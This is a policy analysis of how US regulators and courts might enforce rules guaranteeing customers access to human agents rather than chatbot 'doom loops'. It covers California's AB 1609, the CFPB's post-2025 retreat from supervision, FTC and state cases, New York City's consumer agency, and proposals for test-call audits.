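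Customers might be able to enforce AB 1609 indirectly. AB 1609 "does not establish a private right of action", but California's unfair competition law lets people who lost money sue over a business practice that breaks another law, even one that gives them no right to sue. AB 1609 lacks the express bar on such suits found in the state's privacy statute. A customer who paid a late fee because she could not reach a person could therefore try suing under the unfair competition law. She could seek repayment and a court order but not the $10,000 penalty, and she would face the same good faith defence. Courts have not yet considered the argument.

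### Federal supervision of banks since 2025

Complaints and lawsuits are poor at revealing some of the worst failures, such as a bank's chatbot not recognising reports of fraud, and supervision is better at finding them. An examiner can ask a bank for every chat in which a customer mentioned an unfamiliar payment and compare those chats with the disputes the bank opened. The CFPB's examiners had earlier found banks that delayed investigations until customers confirmed a dispute in writing, which Regulation E forbids.

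The CFPB had also punished companies for this kind of failure. In 2022 it and another federal regulator fined Bank of America $225 million over its handling of prepaid cards for unemployment benefits. The bank had replaced proper investigations of disputed payments with an automated filter that rejected claims and froze accounts. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, to pay customers up to $120 million and to pay a $55 million penalty. Among other failings, the customer service number printed on Cash App's cards led to a recorded message that sent callers back to the app. Existing rules on payment disputes and unfair practices were enough for both cases, without a law guaranteeing access to a human agent.

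Russell Vought became the CFPB's acting director in February 2025 and told staff to stop supervising companies. In an April memo, the agency's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, set out plans to halve the number of examinations, concentrate on the largest banks, and pursue cases with identifiable victims and measurable losses. In May the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents.

One of the withdrawn documents dealt with chatbots. A federal statute requires banks with more than $10 billion in assets to answer customers' requests for account information in a timely way. In 2023 the CFPB advised that a bank could break this law by making customers use a chatbot that did not understand the request or wait excessively long for a representative. The statute still applies, but banks no longer face a regulator that publicly interprets it this way. The CFPB also never proposed the rule against doom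 loops that it had planned in 2024.

The CFPB's leaders defended the retreat by arguing that the agency had used guidance to impose new duties on companies without the public consultation that a formal rule requires. This is a serious objection, since a bank should be able to see its obligations in the law and comment on new ones. They also argued that the CFPB had duplicated the work of the states and other federal agencies, shifted its attention from banks to businesses that Congress had not meant it to concentrate on, and raised the cost of financial services. Customers do ultimately pay part of the cost of unnecessary examinations.

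Critics, including consumer groups and former officials, reply that the remaining authorities cannot do the same job. They are right about large national banks. The CFPB is the main examiner of these banks for compliance with federal consumer law, while state attorneys general can sue them but cannot examine them. A state therefore needs some evidence before it can make much use of its powers, and when a bank misses a fraud report made in a chat, little evidence of it exists outside the bank. The preference for measurable losses also suits customer service poorly, because many people lose an afternoon or give up on $40.

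The CFPB has also loosened its checks on past offenders. In 2023 it ordered Toyota's American lending arm to pay $60 million, partly because the company sent borrowers who wanted to cancel add-on insurance to a hotline where staff kept promoting the products until the customer had asked to cancel three times, then told her to cancel in writing. In May 2025 the CFPB ended that order ahead of schedule, giving up an easy way to find out whether the hotline had improved.

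### Who listens to student loan calls

The US Department of Education hires the federal student loan servicers, so it can check their work as a client and withhold payment without proving a violation in court. In October 2023 it withheld $7.2 million from one servicer, MOHELA, after it failed to send 2.5 million borrowers their bills on time. The department also used to check the quality of servicers' calls with borrowers. These checks can catch mistakes that borrowers never notice, such as wrong advice about a payment plan.

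In 2025 the department stopped checking call quality and cut its workforce by about half, and the CFPB made student loans a low priority in its April memo. The argument about duplication was reasonable for these loans while two federal agencies monitored the servicers, but it became much weaker once both pulled back.

Many states license student loan servicers and can examine them, so borrowers still have some protection. But a state cannot withhold a servicer's federal payments, and borrowers' protection now depends more on where they live. Nobody can tell from public figures whether advice on the calls has become worse, because the checks that would have measured it have ended.

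### Cases by the Federal Trade Commission and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law against most businesses other than banks, has been most active where poor service keeps people paying for subscriptions. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to settle claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime service without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. The FTC also sued Uber in April 2025, alleging that the company told some subscribers to contact customer support to cancel but gave them no way to reach it. Uber disputes the claims.

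These cases rest on a 2010 statute that covers online subscriptions and allows large fines. The FTC has no comparable statute for a chatbot that blocks refunds. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice that breaks no specific rule, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money. A retailer therefore risks a much larger federal penalty for making a subscription hard to cancel than for using a chatbot that keeps customers from getting help with a faulty product.

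The FTC has sued at least one seller of automated agents, but on behalf of the businesses that bought them. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which had advertised its software as able to replace human customer service workers, over allegedly false promises about earnings and refunds.

State attorneys general have taken up some of the cases the CFPB abandoned. In December 2024 the CFPB sued three large banks and the operator of the payment network Zelle. It alleged that the banks' customers had lost more than $870 million to fraud over seven years, and that the banks had told some of them to contact the fraudster for a refund. The CFPB dropped the case in March 2025. That August, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Zelle's operator but not the banks. Her case may make the network safer without addressing how the banks treated customers who asked for help.

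### New York City's consumer agency

DCWP is the American authority most openly interested in automated customer service. Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau under President Biden. According to WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies on such investigations, Mayor Mamdani has expanded DCWP's budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division is helping it investigate more complex practices. The agency may start with a request for information or a cease-and-desist notice, then sue if the company will not settle. It has also sought to hold individuals liable, which partly addresses the problem of managers leaving before their company is fined.

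The agency's suit against CarGurus suggests it is willing to include a chatbot in a wider case, but its routine work gives a better idea of how it counts violations. Quigley (2026), in *NYC tow companies busted for ripping off drivers*, reports on two towing companies that DCWP accused of overcharging drivers and keeping poor records. One, Breen Bros, admitted 250 record-keeping violations, such as issuing blank or phony receipts, and gave up $46,500 for refunds. Investigators found 385 violations at the other, Daniyyel Towing, and the city secured $20,000 for its customers.

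Counts that high suggest that DCWP treats each receipt or transaction as a violation. If it counted each refused customer the same way, 385 violations would bring $1.34 million in fines under the proposed customer service scale. That could close a towing company but would be a minor expense for a large bank. Refunds in the towing cases averaged only $186 and $52 per violation, but many of the violations concerned records and may not have cost drivers anything.

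The towing cases also show that the city has less power over companies it does not license. Quigley writes that it has still struggled to control hundreds of unlicensed tow trucks. DCWP can threaten a licensed company's permission to operate, but it does not license most of the retailers and software companies whose chatbots New Yorkers use. It would have to investigate many of them without entering their offices, which may be in other states. Levine told Sundaram that he wants other cities and states to copy the rule. If several did, a company that ignored one city's fines would have more reason to fix its system everywhere.

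### Test calls

Posing as a customer is the most direct way to find out whether customers can reach a person. No regulator appears to have published such an audit for any of the three new sets of rules, and an audit done now could only give a baseline. The research by Protect Borrowers and Columbia that DCWP cited cannot replace an official test.

American authorities already use the method in health care. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, sets standards for the call centres of private insurers in the scheme. Insurers must keep the average wait for a live person to two minutes or less and lose no more than 5 percent of calls. The agency also pays test callers to check whether people who speak little English, or who use a text telephone because of a disability, can get an answer. A test succeeds if the caller takes no more than about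 eight minutes to reach someone who can help.

Insurers had reason to care about these calls because the results fed into quality ratings that determine large bonus payments. In 2024 a federal judge in Texas ordered the agency to recalculate UnitedHealthcare's ratings because it had wrongly counted a single test call as a failure. The case shows that companies take test calls seriously when money depends on them and will challenge doubtful results. An authority that wants to use tests as evidence needs a fixed script, recordings and enough calls that one mistake cannot decide the outcome.

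Medicare's two-minute standard starts the clock only after the caller has got through the recorded menu, so an insurer could report short waits even if its menu kept half of its callers out of the queue. To avoid this gap, a test for doom loops under the new laws has to start timing when the call connects or the chat window opens, and count everyone who never reaches a person.

State officials can run useful tests cheaply. In 2023 the New York attorney general's office reported on calls to nearly 400 mental health providers listed in 13 insurers' directories. In 86 percent of cases, the provider was unreachable, outside the insurer's network or not taking new patients. Those calls tested directories rather than chatbots, but officials could use the same method to test a company's customer service.

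A California prosecutor could start with 200 attempts to reach a human agent at one company, spread over different hours and channels. If 80 percent of customers got through within 15 minutes, a random sample of 200 would usually come within six percentage points of that figure. Testers who hung up after 15 minutes would wait at most 50 hours in total. They would need accounts with California addresses and a plausible problem with something they had paid for, because the law covers only such customers. If the company offered an appointment instead, the tester would have to keep it and record whether anyone called.

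Some testers should also be owed a refund, to show whether the human agent can pay it. If the company settles the case, the prosecutor could repeat the 200 contacts six months after the settlement, without warning the company, and compare the results.
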